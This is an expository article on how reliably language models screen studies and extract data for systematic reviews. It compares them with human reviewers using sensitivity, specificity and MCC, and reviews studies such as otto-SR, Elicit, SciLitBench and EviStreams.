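# Language models as unchecked evaluators in evidence synthesis: how reliable they are and how to tell

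## Systematic reviews and what it means to leave their steps to a model

A systematic review is a study of other studies. Reviewers write down a question and a set of rules, look for every study that bears on the question, judge how trustworthy each one is, and combine the results. Most clinical guidelines, from blood pressure targets to childhood vaccine schedules, trace back to systematic reviews, as *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) explains. Guideline writers rely on these reviews because single studies can mislead. A trial can be small or badly run, or its result can be due to chance, and an expert who argues from the trials that come to mind will tend to remember those that support their view.

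The number of systematic reviews published each year grew from 1,024 in 1991 to 28,959 in 2014, according to an estimate cited in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020). The paper adds that many recent reviews use weak methods. Cochrane, an international network of researchers, has the reputation for doing the strictest reviews.

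### The steps, from protocol to write-up

The website Evidently Cochrane, for lay readers, illustrates the idea with the question of whether paracetamol works for back pain and is safe. The same question, with invented numbers, can be used to show the whole procedure.

The team begins with a protocol, a public document that sets the rules before anyone has seen results. Here the team might include only randomised trials that compare paracetamol with a placebo in adults with low back pain and report pain after two weeks. Registering the protocol early makes it harder for the team to switch to pain at four weeks after seeing that those results look better.

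Next, a librarian turns the question into search queries for several databases, including terms such as "acetaminophen", the American name for paracetamol. Librarians surveyed for *It takes longer than you think* reported spending an average of 26.9 hours on their part of a review, with a median of 18.5. Suppose 2,000 records remain after duplicates are removed.

Reviewers screen the papers in two passes. They first read titles and abstracts and discard whatever is plainly irrelevant to the question, which leaves perhaps 100 papers. They read those in full and find 12 trials that meet every criterion. The next step is data extraction, in which reviewers copy facts from the 12 papers into a form: how many patients each group had, their average pain score at two weeks, how widely the scores varied, and what side effects they reported. Reviewers also judge each trial's risk of bias by checking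 whether chance alone decided who got the drug, whether the patients knew what they were taking, and whether many of them dropped out of one group.

Pooling, or meta-analysis, combines the 12 results into one. In the simplest version, each trial's result *y* gets a weight *w* = 1/SE², where SE is the standard error, a measure of how imprecise the result is, and the pooled result is Σ*wy*/Σ*w*. Suppose one trial finds that paracetamol lowers pain by 4 points with a standard error of 2, and another finds 1 point with a standard error of 1. The weights are 0.25 and 1, and the pooled effect is 1.6 points. If someone enters the first trial's standard deviation, 20, as its standard error, its weight falls to 0.0025 and the pooled effect drops to 1.0. This kind of mistake is common, and readers can't detect it from the pooled result alone.

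The team then rates how much confidence to place in the pooled result, usually on the GRADE scale, which runs from high to very low. Finally, it writes up the review.

A trial wrongly excluded during screening is harder to find afterwards than a wrong number in the table. Anyone who opens the original paper can catch the wrong number, but the excluded trial never appears in the table, so readers have no entry to check.

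### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Abstract screening is the easiest step to score because every record gets a yes or a no. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* (2025) reports a small comparison in which the AI platform ISLaR and a group of human reviewers screened the same 160 abstracts.

| | Humans included | Humans excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Platform included | 107 | 17 |
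| Platform excluded | 12 | 24 |

Sensitivity, which some papers call recall, is the share of eligible records that the method finds, here 107 of 119, or 90%. Specificity is the share of ineligible records that the method rejects, here 24 of 41, or 59%. Precision is the share of selected records that are eligible, here 107 of 124, or 86%.

That precision depends heavily on the unusual set of records, three quarters of which were eligible. With the same sensitivity and specificity, but 2,000 records of which 100 are eligible, the platform would keep 90 eligible records and about 790 ineligible ones, for a precision of 10%. Sensitivity matters most in screening because full-text reading can remove ineligible records later, but no later step recovers the eligible ones that screening missed.

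All three figures treat the human answers as correct. Answers used this way are called a reference standard, and their accuracy depends on the people who gave them. ISLaR's human reviewers disagreed with each other on 22 of the 160 abstracts, and another researcher settled the disagreements. Six of the 29 errors counted against the platform were on those 22 abstracts.

### Why two people do each judgement

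Most evidence-synthesis organisations recommend that two people screen every record independently, though Cochrane allows a single screener for the first pass when a team cannot manage two. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, Gartlehner and colleagues (2020) measured what a second screener adds. In a randomised trial, 280 participants on Cochrane's crowdsourcing platform made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews. One screener had a sensitivity of 86.6% and two had 97.5%, so the share of relevant studies missed fell from 13% to 3%. But specificity fell from 79.2% to 68.7%, as one would expect if a pair keeps any abstract that either member wants to keep.

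If two reviewers' misses were independent, a pair would miss 13.4% of 13.4%, or 1.8%, of relevant abstracts. The trial's figure of 2.5% is close to that, given its margin of error. On irrelevant abstracts, independent judgements would give a pair a specificity of about 63%. The actual figure was higher, so reviewers do share some mistakes. A second reader protects a review only by making mistakes on different records from the first, which matters a good deal when one of the two is a model.

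Other measurements of single screeners vary widely. *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses* cites three older benchmark studies, in which individual screeners found between 47% and 90% of eligible studies, while pairs missed at most about 1%. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* summarises an earlier review in which single screening missed a median of 5% of eligible studies, with a range from 0 to 58%. It is less clear whether the missed studies change a review's conclusions. Of two analyses that examined this, one found no change and the other found substantial changes in three of six screenings.

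A second reviewer adds many hours of work. Wang and colleagues cite estimates of 0.9 minutes per reviewer to screen an abstract, 7 to screen a full text and 53 to extract data from one study. For the paracetamol review, that comes to about 52 hours for one person and 105 for two, not counting time to settle disagreements or judge risk of bias. More than half of those hours go to abstracts. Using one screener instead of two saves roughly 60% of screening time, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. Waiting, drafting and peer review make the whole process much longer. In *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*, Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017) found that 195 registered reviews took a mean of 67 weeks from registration to publication, by which time some of the evidence can be out of date.

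### How often people get it wrong

Wang and colleagues examined 25 reviews from one American centre and found that 10.76% of individual abstract decisions disagreed with the final list of included studies. This error rate includes every abstract that a screener sent to full-text review and the team later rejected, even though a careful screener should send doubtful abstracts forward. On the paper's own averages, about 18% of records passed the abstract stage and 5.5% made the final list, so these cautious inclusions must account for more than half of the "errors". This kind of data also cannot reveal studies that both reviewers wrongly rejected.

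Tahmasebi and colleagues write that around 15% of extracted data items contain errors, citing *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017). That review gives no overall figure of 15%. It describes six studies individually without pooling them. The nearest match is an experiment by Horton's group in which people with little, moderate or long experience extracted data from the same trials. Mathes and colleagues report that the median rate of wrong values was between 13.6% and 15.7% across the three groups, with no detectable difference in accuracy by experience. Omissions added another 10% to 12%, for a total of about 25%. So 15% is a fair figure for wrong entries in that one experiment, but it is too low if omissions count as errors. A later randomised trial, presented to Cochrane as *Data abstraction assistant: new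 tool saves time without compromising accuracy*, found a similar rate, with 17% to 18% of items wrong on forms with a median of 121 items per study.

The other studies in the 2017 review report rates from 8% to 63%, largely because they count different things. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) show how much the unit matters in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*. They checked 201 published reviews of side effects against their sources and could not reproduce the data for 17% of 10,386 trials, but these failures affected 67% of the meta-analyses and 85% of the reviews. About half of the failures were numerical errors. In another 30%, the outcome was defined too vaguely to tell whether the number was right, so data that could not be reproduced were not necessarily wrong.

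Most of these errors had little effect on the results, but a few were serious. When Xu and colleagues re-ran 288 meta-analyses with corrected data, 10 changed direction and 19 gained or lost statistical significance. Results are especially vulnerable to errors when events are rare. If two people die in one group and one dies in an equally large control group, the relative risk is 2, but miscopying the two as a one lowers it to 1, which means no difference in risk.

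About 83% of the reviews that Xu and colleagues examined reported having two extractors, so a second person is no guarantee against extraction errors either. In *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024), a trial with 100 postgraduate students, 60% to 65% of the extracted studies contained an error at first, and 40% to 45% still did after double-checking. Students may do worse than professional reviewers, but the human process that a model would replace is still slow and error-prone, and any fair comparison has to take that into account.

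### How a language model does the work

Software has helped with screening for years. The older tools are trained classifiers. A reviewer labels a batch of records as relevant or irrelevant, and the program learns which words and phrases are associated with each label. It then scores the remaining records so that the reviewer can start with those most likely to be relevant.

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, needs no labelled batch. The reviewer gives it the eligibility criteria in ordinary prose and an abstract or whole paper, then asks for a decision and a reason. For a back-pain trial, the model might reply "exclude" and give as its reason that the control group took ibuprofen. For extraction, the reviewer supplies the blank form and asks for each value and the passage it came from. The same model can also judge bias or draft the text. But its decisions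 depend on the wording of the criteria, as earlier tools' decisions depended on the labels, and it may answer the same request differently if asked again.

Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, found 222 studies of such tools published between 2021 and early 2025. Of these, 137 covered title and abstract screening and 58 covered data extraction. None of the 222 compared an older classifier with a language model, and only nine reported time or workload.

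### Degrees of delegation

"Using AI" in a review can mean quite different things, depending on what a person still looks at.

In the lightest use, the model proposes search terms or ranks records by likely relevance, and people make every decision.

A model can also act as the second reviewer alongside one human, with another person resolving conflicts. *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* (2019) tested this with an older classifier. The program marked 2% of abstracts as relevant, while the published review had kept 10%, so it would rarely catch a study that the human missed. When the program and the human screener disagreed, the person resolving the conflict mostly sided with the human.

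With more delegation, the model decides and a person checks everything. This resembles the common human routine in which one person extracts data and another verifies it, and the evidence on that routine is mixed. One small comparison in Mathes and colleagues found more errors with this routine than with two independent extractors. The larger Data Abstraction Assistant trial found no real difference in errors, and the routine saved 52 minutes per study. The checker sees the first answer before forming a view, so the two judgements are not independent.

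Alternatively, the model decides and a person checks a sample. Rapid reviews, which trade some rigour for speed, already check human reviewers in a similar way. *Rapid Reviews* (2026) recommends that two reviewers screen a share of the records, say 20%, and that one carries on alone if they agree well enough. Checking a sample can show roughly how many errors remain in the other records, but it doesn't remove them.

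Finally, the model's output can go straight into the next step without anyone checking it, which is what "unchecked" or "autonomous" use means. Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* describes Cochrane's current evaluation of AI tools, which compares fully automated, semi-automated and human-only work in 10 to 15 real review updates. Keeping these arms separate is essential because a good result for a model with human oversight is little evidence of how well the model works alone.

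Researchers disagree about how far along this scale a team should go. Wang and colleagues argue that a tool with error rates similar to people's may be good enough to replace one reader of a pair. *ARISMA*, a proposed guideline for AI-assisted reviews (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), would keep a human accountable for every consequential scientific decision and accept a model only as a "reversible assistant" whose work people can inspect and undo. Better accuracy would not by itself meet that requirement, but it would change how much work the requirement creates. Evidence of accuracy has to be specific to the task and the comparison, because a model might be reliable enough to screen abstracts but unfit to judge bias, or more accurate than a lone screener but less accurate than a pair. A high score means little unless the model was tested on reviews whose answers it had not already seen, against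 a reference standard better than the people it would replace.

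## Finding and screening studies

A librarian's database search is deliberately broad, so most of the records it returns are irrelevant. But the query is a few lines of text that anyone can read, criticise and rerun.

### What AI search agents do

An AI search agent takes a question in ordinary prose and returns a ranked list of papers, often with a written report. It searches by keyword and by similarity of meaning, follows citations from promising papers, and has a language model judge how relevant each result is. It repeats these steps several times. Tay argues in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* that this loop matters more than the final report. Elicit, Undermind and Consensus are commercial tools of this general kind. The EPPI Centre, a research group in London, points out that all three depend heavily on one database, Semantic Scholar. Running a question through all of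 them is therefore less of a cross-check than it seems.

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, entered the questions from four recent reviews into Elicit in February and March 2025. Elicit, which they describe as running on OpenAI's GPT-3, screened the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant, using criteria that Lau and Golder had adjusted to match each review. After screening, it had found an average of 39.5% of the eligible studies, compared with 94.5% for the original searches. The 94.5% figure is generous because the list of eligible studies consisted of those included in the original reviews plus 11 that only Elicit found, so it left out any study that both methods missed.

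The gap is still very large, and most of it arose before screening. Of the 125 originally included studies that Elicit missed, 91 did not rank in the top 500, and Elicit rejected the other 34 when it applied the criteria. Semantic Scholar held 76 of the 91, so the ranking caused more of these misses than gaps in the database did.

Elicit did much better on precision, at 42% against 8% for the original searches. This fits Tay's view in *AI Academic Search and the Missing Middle of Literature Discovery* that these tools put more useful papers in the first 10 or 50 results than a database search does but don't offer "Cochrane-grade recall". Someone who wants a quick sense of a field would reasonably prefer Elicit.

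Other evaluations report even lower recall. Adam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search*, summarises 18 studies of 22 search tools, gathered up to October 2025 for a US government health agency. Compared with searches developed by people, the tools had a median recall of 17%, but recall ranged from 0 to 97%, so the median is a poor guide to any particular product.

### Newer models, and the same question asked twice

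Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the best recent test, reported in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* In July 2026 they put questions from 20 newly published Cochrane reviews to three chatbots with web search, in ordinary chat mode. On average, an answer from ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 cited 63.1% of the studies the Cochrane reviewers had included, compared with 37.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of the difference came from how many studies each chatbot listed, about 16 per answer for ChatGPT and 4 for Gemini. Invented references were rare, and all 23 came from Claude.

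Even these figures may overstate how well the chatbots performed. The prompts told them to avoid reviews, but the Cochrane reviews that Liu and colleagues used to score the answers were on the open web, and 11 of Claude's answers referred to the review they were scored against. The other chatbots may have read the reviews without mentioning it.

The team put each question to three chatbots, using three descriptions of the user and repeating each combination four times, which gave 36 answers per question. Even combined, the answers missed 114 of the 442 eligible studies, about a quarter. The missing studies tended to be small, with a median of 97 participants against 195 for the studies that at least one answer cited. Small trials carry little weight in a pooled result, so leaving them out may distort the estimate less than leaving out larger ones would. But reviews of rare diseases often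 have only small trials to work with, and reviewers also compare small trials with large ones to look for signs that unfavourable results went unpublished.

Repeating a search with the same prompt changes the list of studies a language model returns. Liu and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of studies two lists share divided by the number that appear on either. Counting only eligible studies, the index averaged 0.80 for ChatGPT, 0.61 for Claude and 0.56 for Gemini. For two lists of equal length, an index of 0.80 means that about 89% of the studies on one are also on the other, and 0.56 means about 72%. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), which covers deep research products from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, describes a similar problem, with the same agent producing markedly different reports when given one prompt repeatedly. A librarian's query can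 also miss studies, but it misses the same ones each time, and a colleague can see why.

Agents appear to do even worse on some benchmarks that score them against the papers experts cite. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep research agents, built on OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the expert-cited papers, and a re-test with newer agents reached at most 25.1%. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) disputes this way of scoring. In its tests, a language model judge rated only 51% of the papers on human reference lists as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of the papers chosen by the best automated rankings. The objection is partly justified for ordinary reference lists, since authors cite papers for many reasons. It applies much less to a Cochrane list of included trials, because reviewers have checked each trial against written criteria.

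### Finding a study and then leaving it out

An agent can also find a study and then leave it out. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) tested systems on 86 published meta-analyses, using a closed collection of 140,585 articles that contained the studies those meta-analyses included. A search program trained for the task put 91.7% of the right articles in its top 200. A language model then read the 200 abstracts and wrote a report listing the studies it would include. The best final lists contained 51.2% of the right articles.

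Irrelevant abstracts were not the main cause of the omissions. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the correct articles, it still listed just 48.0% of them. Length may be part of the explanation, since the models listed 10 to 13 articles on average, while the reference lists averaged 19.5. Models asked to write a report seem to pick a representative selection when the task calls for a complete list. But adding a separate step to screen titles and abstracts before writing didn't fix the problem, as GPT-5.4 still kept only 49.0% of the correct articles that reached it.

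A more modest use of a model is to have it write the query and let the database run the search. The query stays readable and repeatable. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) reports a test of this on 81 reviews. A first method reached an average recall of 0.62, and a better prompt for breaking the question into its parts raised that to 0.87. Of the 81 improved queries, 62 found every target study and three found none. The test left out reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 records, and queries for such broad searches are the hardest to get right. An agent can find the occasional study that the databases don't index, but for a review that needs every trial, the evidence supports using one only to supplement a database search.

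### Turning criteria into a prompt

Screening starts from the eligibility criteria in the protocol, which usually leave many cases undecided. If the criterion is "adults with low back pain", for example, it is unclear whether to include studies of sciatica or a trial that enrolled people from age 16. A human team settles such cases in meetings, but someone has to write the decisions down for a model.

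*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) describes screening for a review of the social meaning of eye gaze, in which a paper could mention eye tracking throughout and still be irrelevant. The lead author and four assistants each screened the same 28 records, discussed their disagreements and revised the screening manual. The team then turned the manual into a prompt with help from ChatGPT.

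Models screen abstracts better when the prompt spells out the rules. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a real review of research about automating reviews. The score was F2, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 5*PR*/(4*P* + *R*) and so gives recall more weight. Asking whether an abstract met the inclusion criteria raised F2 by 17.0% over a general request to classify it. Requiring the model to reason about exclusion as well brought the gain to 28.8%. Adding worked examples made no difference on average, though some of the stronger models did best with them.

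The wording of the prompt also affects how readily a model includes records. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) wrote five versions of one prompt that leaned towards inclusion to different degrees, from not at all to "extreme". With a stronger lean, the models kept more eligible records but also more irrelevant ones. GPT-4o balanced sensitivity and specificity best with the extreme version and Claude Sonnet 3.5 with no lean, so a prompt tuned for one model can't be assumed to suit another.

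The number of records a model screens at once may matter as much as the wording of the prompt. When Figalová and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 files of about 100 records, it kept 82.6% of the eligible ones. When they gave it all 1,131 records in one file, it kept 66.8%. Gemini 3 dropped from 77.2% to 66.1%. These were single runs through a web interface, so the cause is unclear, but a team that uploads all its records in one file may lose many eligible ones.

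### "Unclear" and the full-text stage

Abstracts often leave out details such as the patients' ages. Careful human screeners keep doubtful records, and a model needs explicit instructions to do the same. Figalová and colleagues gave their model an "Unclear" category and kept every record the model put there. Sanghera's team also kept any record for which the model returned an error or no usable answer. Some evaluations drop such records from the count, which makes a model look more decisive than it is.

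In Lau and Golder's test, Elicit applied the opposite rule, rejecting eligible studies for reasons such as "uncertainty regarding specific age range". It rejected one study that met every criterion because the study scored 4.8 on Elicit's scale and the cut-off required more than 4.8.

At the full-text stage the model reads the whole paper, so there should be fewer unclear cases, but the length causes other problems. Many of the smaller models in *SciLitBench* failed to return a plain yes or no, so Zabaleta and Lin had to add a second model to convert their answers. Asking a model to reason through the criteria first raised the average F2 from 0.681 to 0.708. Adding a researcher's short justification and a quotation from the paper to each of the examples given to the model raised F2 from 0.551 to 0.633.

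The baseline for these scores is high, because 172 of the 200 full texts that the researchers labelled by hand for this stage were eligible. On papers with that mix, keeping every paper without reading any would have a precision of 86%, a recall of 100% and an F2 of 0.97. When Zabaleta and Lin chose a setting that missed nothing in their test and ran it on the other 812 papers, it rejected only 27. In this review, then, there was almost nothing useful for the models to do at the full-text stage. A review in which most full texts fail the criteria would be a better test.

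### otto-SR and the people it competed with

The best-known claim that a model can screen better than people comes from *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025), which introduced otto-SR. A group led from the University of Toronto developed otto-SR, a chain of language-model steps that screens articles, extracts data and judges risk of bias. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens both abstracts and full texts, according to otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*.

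The screening test used 32,357 citations from five published reviews, and the reference standard was the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full texts. otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for the human comparison group. The model and the people rejected irrelevant records about equally well, but the people missed more than five times as many eligible ones.

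How impressive this is depends on who the people were. One abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes them as graduate-level researchers. The abstract from June 2025 calls the comparison "traditional dual human workflows", which suggests two screeners per record. Published figures elsewhere make 81.7% look much more like one person's work:

| Study | One human screener | Two, keeping what either keeps |
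|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner's randomised trial | 86.6% | 97.5% |
| Sanghera and colleagues | 77.5% (best of three) | – |
| Figalová and colleagues | 82.9% | 98.1% |

The second reader in the last row was a team of four assistants who divided the records. That pair's figure is also somewhat inflated, because Figalová and colleagues checked the full text only of records that at least one of four screenings had kept, and two of those screenings were the pair's own.

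If the otto-SR comparison did use pairs of screeners, they performed unusually poorly, though the task itself may explain this. Outsiders who rescreen someone else's review don't know the original team's unwritten rules, and every departure from them counts as an error. A study also has to pass both abstract and full-text screening, so a screener who keeps 90% of eligible records at each stage ends up with only 81%. Both difficulties apply to the model too, so its 96.7% is a strong result. A fair reading is that GPT-4.1 clearly beat these particular screeners and came close to what a good pair achieved in Gartlehner's trial. The model's figure and that pair's figure come from different reviews, so a difference of less than one point isn't enough to rank them.

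### Ten thousand records, a hundred of them eligible

Percentages don't show how far ineligible records outnumber eligible ones in screening. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records and 100 are eligible. The table applies otto-SR's published rates, those of its human comparison group, and the rule "reject everything" to this example.

| | Eligible records missed | Ineligible records kept | Accuracy |
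|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 3 | 208 | 97.9% |
| Graduate-level screeners | 18 | 188 | 97.9% |
| Reject everything | 100 | 0 | 99.0% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not distinguish between the first two rows and ranks the useless third row highest. Because 9,900 of the records are ineligible, correct rejections account for nearly all of the score.

Real models can have high screening accuracy while missing most or all of the eligible studies. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed a benchmark in which one review had about 4,500 records, 172 of them eligible. Of two small models, gemma:7b found none of the 172 and had an accuracy of 96.2%, while llama3.1:8b found 82 and had an accuracy of 91.8%. Choosing between them by accuracy would therefore favour gemma:7b. In *MetaSyn*, GPT-5.4 had a screening accuracy of 95.1% with the standard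 search, but its final lists held less than half of the right articles.

The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. At seven minutes per full text, one reader would need roughly 24 hours to check the 208 records that otto-SR wrongly kept. Reviewers normally don't look at a wrongly rejected trial again, so the pooled result leaves out its patients.

Madeyski and colleagues therefore recommend leading with what they call Lost Evidence, the share of eligible records missed, which is 1 minus sensitivity. For ranking models they start from the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. With TP and TN as the numbers of records correctly kept and correctly rejected, and FP and FN as the numbers wrongly kept and wrongly rejected, it is

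MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and guessing scores about 0. Rejecting every record makes the formula 0/0, so that strategy gets no credit. A weighted version, WMCC, counts each eligible record ten times. In the 10,000-record example, otto-SR gets a WMCC of 0.88 and the human screeners get 0.80.

The choice of metric can determine which model a team uses. In one software-engineering review with 9,695 articles, the model with the best accuracy lost 63.3% of the eligible studies, the one with the best MCC lost 43.9%, and the one with the best WMCC lost 5.8%. The ten-to-one weighting in WMCC is a judgement, though, and Madeyski and colleagues say the review's stakeholders should set it. At seven minutes per full text, that weighting treats a lost study as equivalent to 70 minutes of reading, and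 many guideline panels would set it far higher.

They also ask every evaluation to publish all four counts, so that readers can apply their own weights. Only 24% of the 29 papers they examined did. Five of the papers claimed workload savings, but none of them assigned a weight to missed studies.

### Combining two models

If one screener misses too many eligible records, a team can add a second and keep any record that either one includes. Suppose two models each have 95% sensitivity and their errors are independent. Both miss an eligible record 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so the pair has a sensitivity of 99.75%. If the team keeps only the records that both models include, sensitivity falls to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%.

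Keeping every record that either model marks as eligible also keeps more ineligible ones. If each model has a specificity of 97.9%, this rule misses about 0.25 eligible records among the 10,000 and wrongly keeps 411. Requiring both models to mark a record as eligible misses about 10 and wrongly keeps 4. The first rule is usually better for excluding records without a human check, because missing an eligible study does more harm than keeping an ineligible one. The second is better for picking a short list for urgent reading.

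Sanghera and colleagues tested both rules on 23 Cochrane reviews, using models from 2024 and earlier. They started with a development set of 800 records that contained every eligible study and a sample of ineligible ones. On this set, 66 pairs of two models, or of a model and a person, found every eligible record under the rule that keeps a record if either member of the pair accepts it. The highest precision among these pairs was 45.8%.

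This result is weaker evidence for combining models than it appears. The eleven pairings that tied for the best precision all included GPT-3.5 with a prompt that strongly favoured inclusion, and that model found every eligible record by itself. Under a rule that keeps any record either model accepts, the second model could only have added ineligible records. When the researchers screened all 119,695 records from the repeated searches, the best precision for these combinations fell to 14.5%, and single models had between 0.4% and 9.6%. At 0.4%, people would read 250 full texts for each eligible study. The larger run also wasn't an independent test of sensitivity, because its eligible studies were the ones the researchers had used to choose the prompts.

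Voting is a compromise between the two rules. Zabaleta and Lin had their five best model set-ups vote, and keeping records with at least three votes in favour gave an F2 of 0.808, a little above the best single model's 0.786. For real use they chose a more cautious rule, which kept a record if it passed either that vote or a looser one among ten set-ups. This rule found every eligible record in their test, with a precision of 27.5%. That works out to an F2 of only 0.65, so they would not have chosen this rule if they had picked the one with the highest F2, even though F2 is designed to favour recall.

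They then ran this combination on the 40,981 records that nobody had labelled. It kept 4,165, and people confirmed 1,767 of those as eligible. To check the rejected records, the researchers read 500 of the 36,816 and found two that should have been kept. If that 0.4% error rate holds for all the rejected records, about 147 eligible records were missed and sensitivity was about 92%, compared with 100% in the earlier test. With only two errors in the sample, the true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 77% and 99%. When eligible records are rare, even a low error rate among the rejected records can mean missing a large share of the eligible ones.

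### Running the same model again

The easiest way to add a second screener is to run the same model again. In Sanghera's study, repeat runs of the older models agreed closely, with median kappas from 0.87 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In March 2026, Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice on their 1,131 records, with the same prompt and files, and compared the decisions on each record. The first run kept 82.6% of the eligible records and the second kept 82.9%. The two runs agreed on 91.7% of all records.

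The remaining 94 records included 29 eligible studies. Of these, the first run kept 14 and the second kept only the other 15. The choice of run therefore determined whether 9% of the eligible studies were included, and no summary score would have shown this.

Including every record that either run kept raised sensitivity to 87.3%. It would have been about 97% if the two runs had missed records independently. Both runs rejected the same 40 eligible records, compared with the nine or ten expected by chance. Repeating the screening removes a model's random errors but not its systematic ones, which were the larger share here. These results don't show whether a different model would miss different records, and the 99.75% in the earlier example depends on that.

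Adding a human screener helped GPT-5.4 far more than adding a second run did. The lead author and GPT-5.4 together found 97.2% of the eligible records, and the lead author and the human team found 98.1%, with almost the same number of full texts to read. Both figures are somewhat too high, because all three screenings helped decide which records got a full-text check. A later GPT-5.4 run, which screened records in groups of ten, kept 13 that every earlier screening had rejected. The researchers rechecked these and thought two should have had a full-text reading. They conclude that a model can usefully screen alongside people in a review like theirs, but that a team shouldn't let an unvalidated run exclude records by itself.

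## Extracting the data

When a trial passes screening, reviewers extract a few numbers from it for the meta-analysis. For a binary outcome, which either happens to a patient or doesn't, they need four: the number of patients who had the event and the number analysed, in each of two groups. In the paracetamol review, that might be 12 of 150 patients with nausea on the drug and 9 of 148 on placebo. For a continuous outcome, such as a pain score, they need six: the mean, the standard deviation (a measure of how much patients' scores vary) and the number of patients analysed, in each group.

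Extracting these numbers involves choosing the right ones from the trial report. A report may give pain scores at one, two, four and twelve weeks. For each of those times, it may give results both for everyone who was randomised and for those who finished treatment, each as final scores and as changes from the start. That makes 16 possible sets of six numbers, and the protocol specifies one of them.

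### Result identity

A number's result identity is the comparison, population, outcome, time point and analysis it belongs to. A model can copy a number correctly but get its result identity wrong. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a stroke trial, in which an AI agent entered deaths in hospital (42 of 178 patients and 44 of 174) as deaths at 90 days. The correct 90-day figures were 68 of 177 and 71 of 171. The relative risk is about 0.93 either way, so the mistake would hardly change a pooled relative risk, but it makes the risk of dying by 90 days look about 15 percentage points too low in both groups.

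Models are often much better at reading numbers than at working out what those numbers describe. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested these skills separately, using papers on how tightly the muscle protein troponin binds calcium. The models got the two binding constants right in 99.0% and 99.8% of cases, but correctly identified which preparation of troponin the constants came from in only 80.7%.

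Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, found a steeper drop. They tested GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3-VL on 52 papers from five fields and scored the results with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The average F1 was 0.70 for sample size, 0.72 for the country of the study, and 0.00 for a full record, which joins two variables to the statistical method, the conditions and the effect size.

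That zero probably exaggerates the problem. A record counted as correct only if every part matched one annotator's version, and the paper elsewhere gives a recall of 0.45 for the same kind of record in papers with few results, which can't come from the same scoring. Many of the papers also contained far more results than a typical trial report, with up to 78 effect sizes each. The types of mistake are more informative than the score. In tasks that paired variables, 15.5% of the wrong answers swapped the predictor and the outcome. In tasks that also asked for the method or the effect, 21.6% of the wrong answers attached a real pair of variables to the wrong analysis.

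### What the mistakes look like in trials

Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026), in *EviStreams*, tested newer models on studies closer to those in an ordinary medical review. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 125 studies from published reviews, mostly in dentistry, and compared the output with data that two reviewers had extracted independently. In 43 trials of ibuprofen for children after surgery, all three models had an F1 of 0.92 to 0.94 for patient characteristics, but 0.75 to 0.80 for the outcome numbers that go into a meta-analysis.

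The team then examined 1,003 disagreements between the models and the published data, from 52 studies chosen largely for their low-scoring fields. A language model sorted the disagreements first, and an expert in review methods checked every label. Only 298 turned out to be the models' mistakes:

| Mistake | Number |
|---|---|
| Left out a whole row, such as a subgroup or a later time point | 75 |
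| Answered "not reported" when the paper gave the value | 63 |
| Took the value from the wrong arm, table or time point | 60 |
| Took it from the wrong group of patients or a neighbouring column | 49 |
| Used the wrong denominator or a passage about something else | 37 |
| Mixed up the treatments of two arms | 14 |

Omissions account for 138 of these mistakes, and nearly all the rest are failures to identify the right result. No category covers numbers that a model made up.

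In 27% of the disagreements, the reviewers' published entry was wrong, blank or wrongly marked "not reported", so the published data were at fault almost as often as the models. Another 24% came from unwritten conventions, such as reading a value off a graph. An F1 of 0.77 therefore understates how well these models read the papers, though the sample was too selective to say by how much.

*meta-pipe* (2026), an automated review pipeline, lists similar known failures: using the wrong table, misidentifying the main outcome, and confusing intention-to-treat results with per-protocol ones. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all patients in the group they were randomised to, while a per-protocol analysis counts only those who followed the treatment plan. The two can give quite different answers when many patients drop out.

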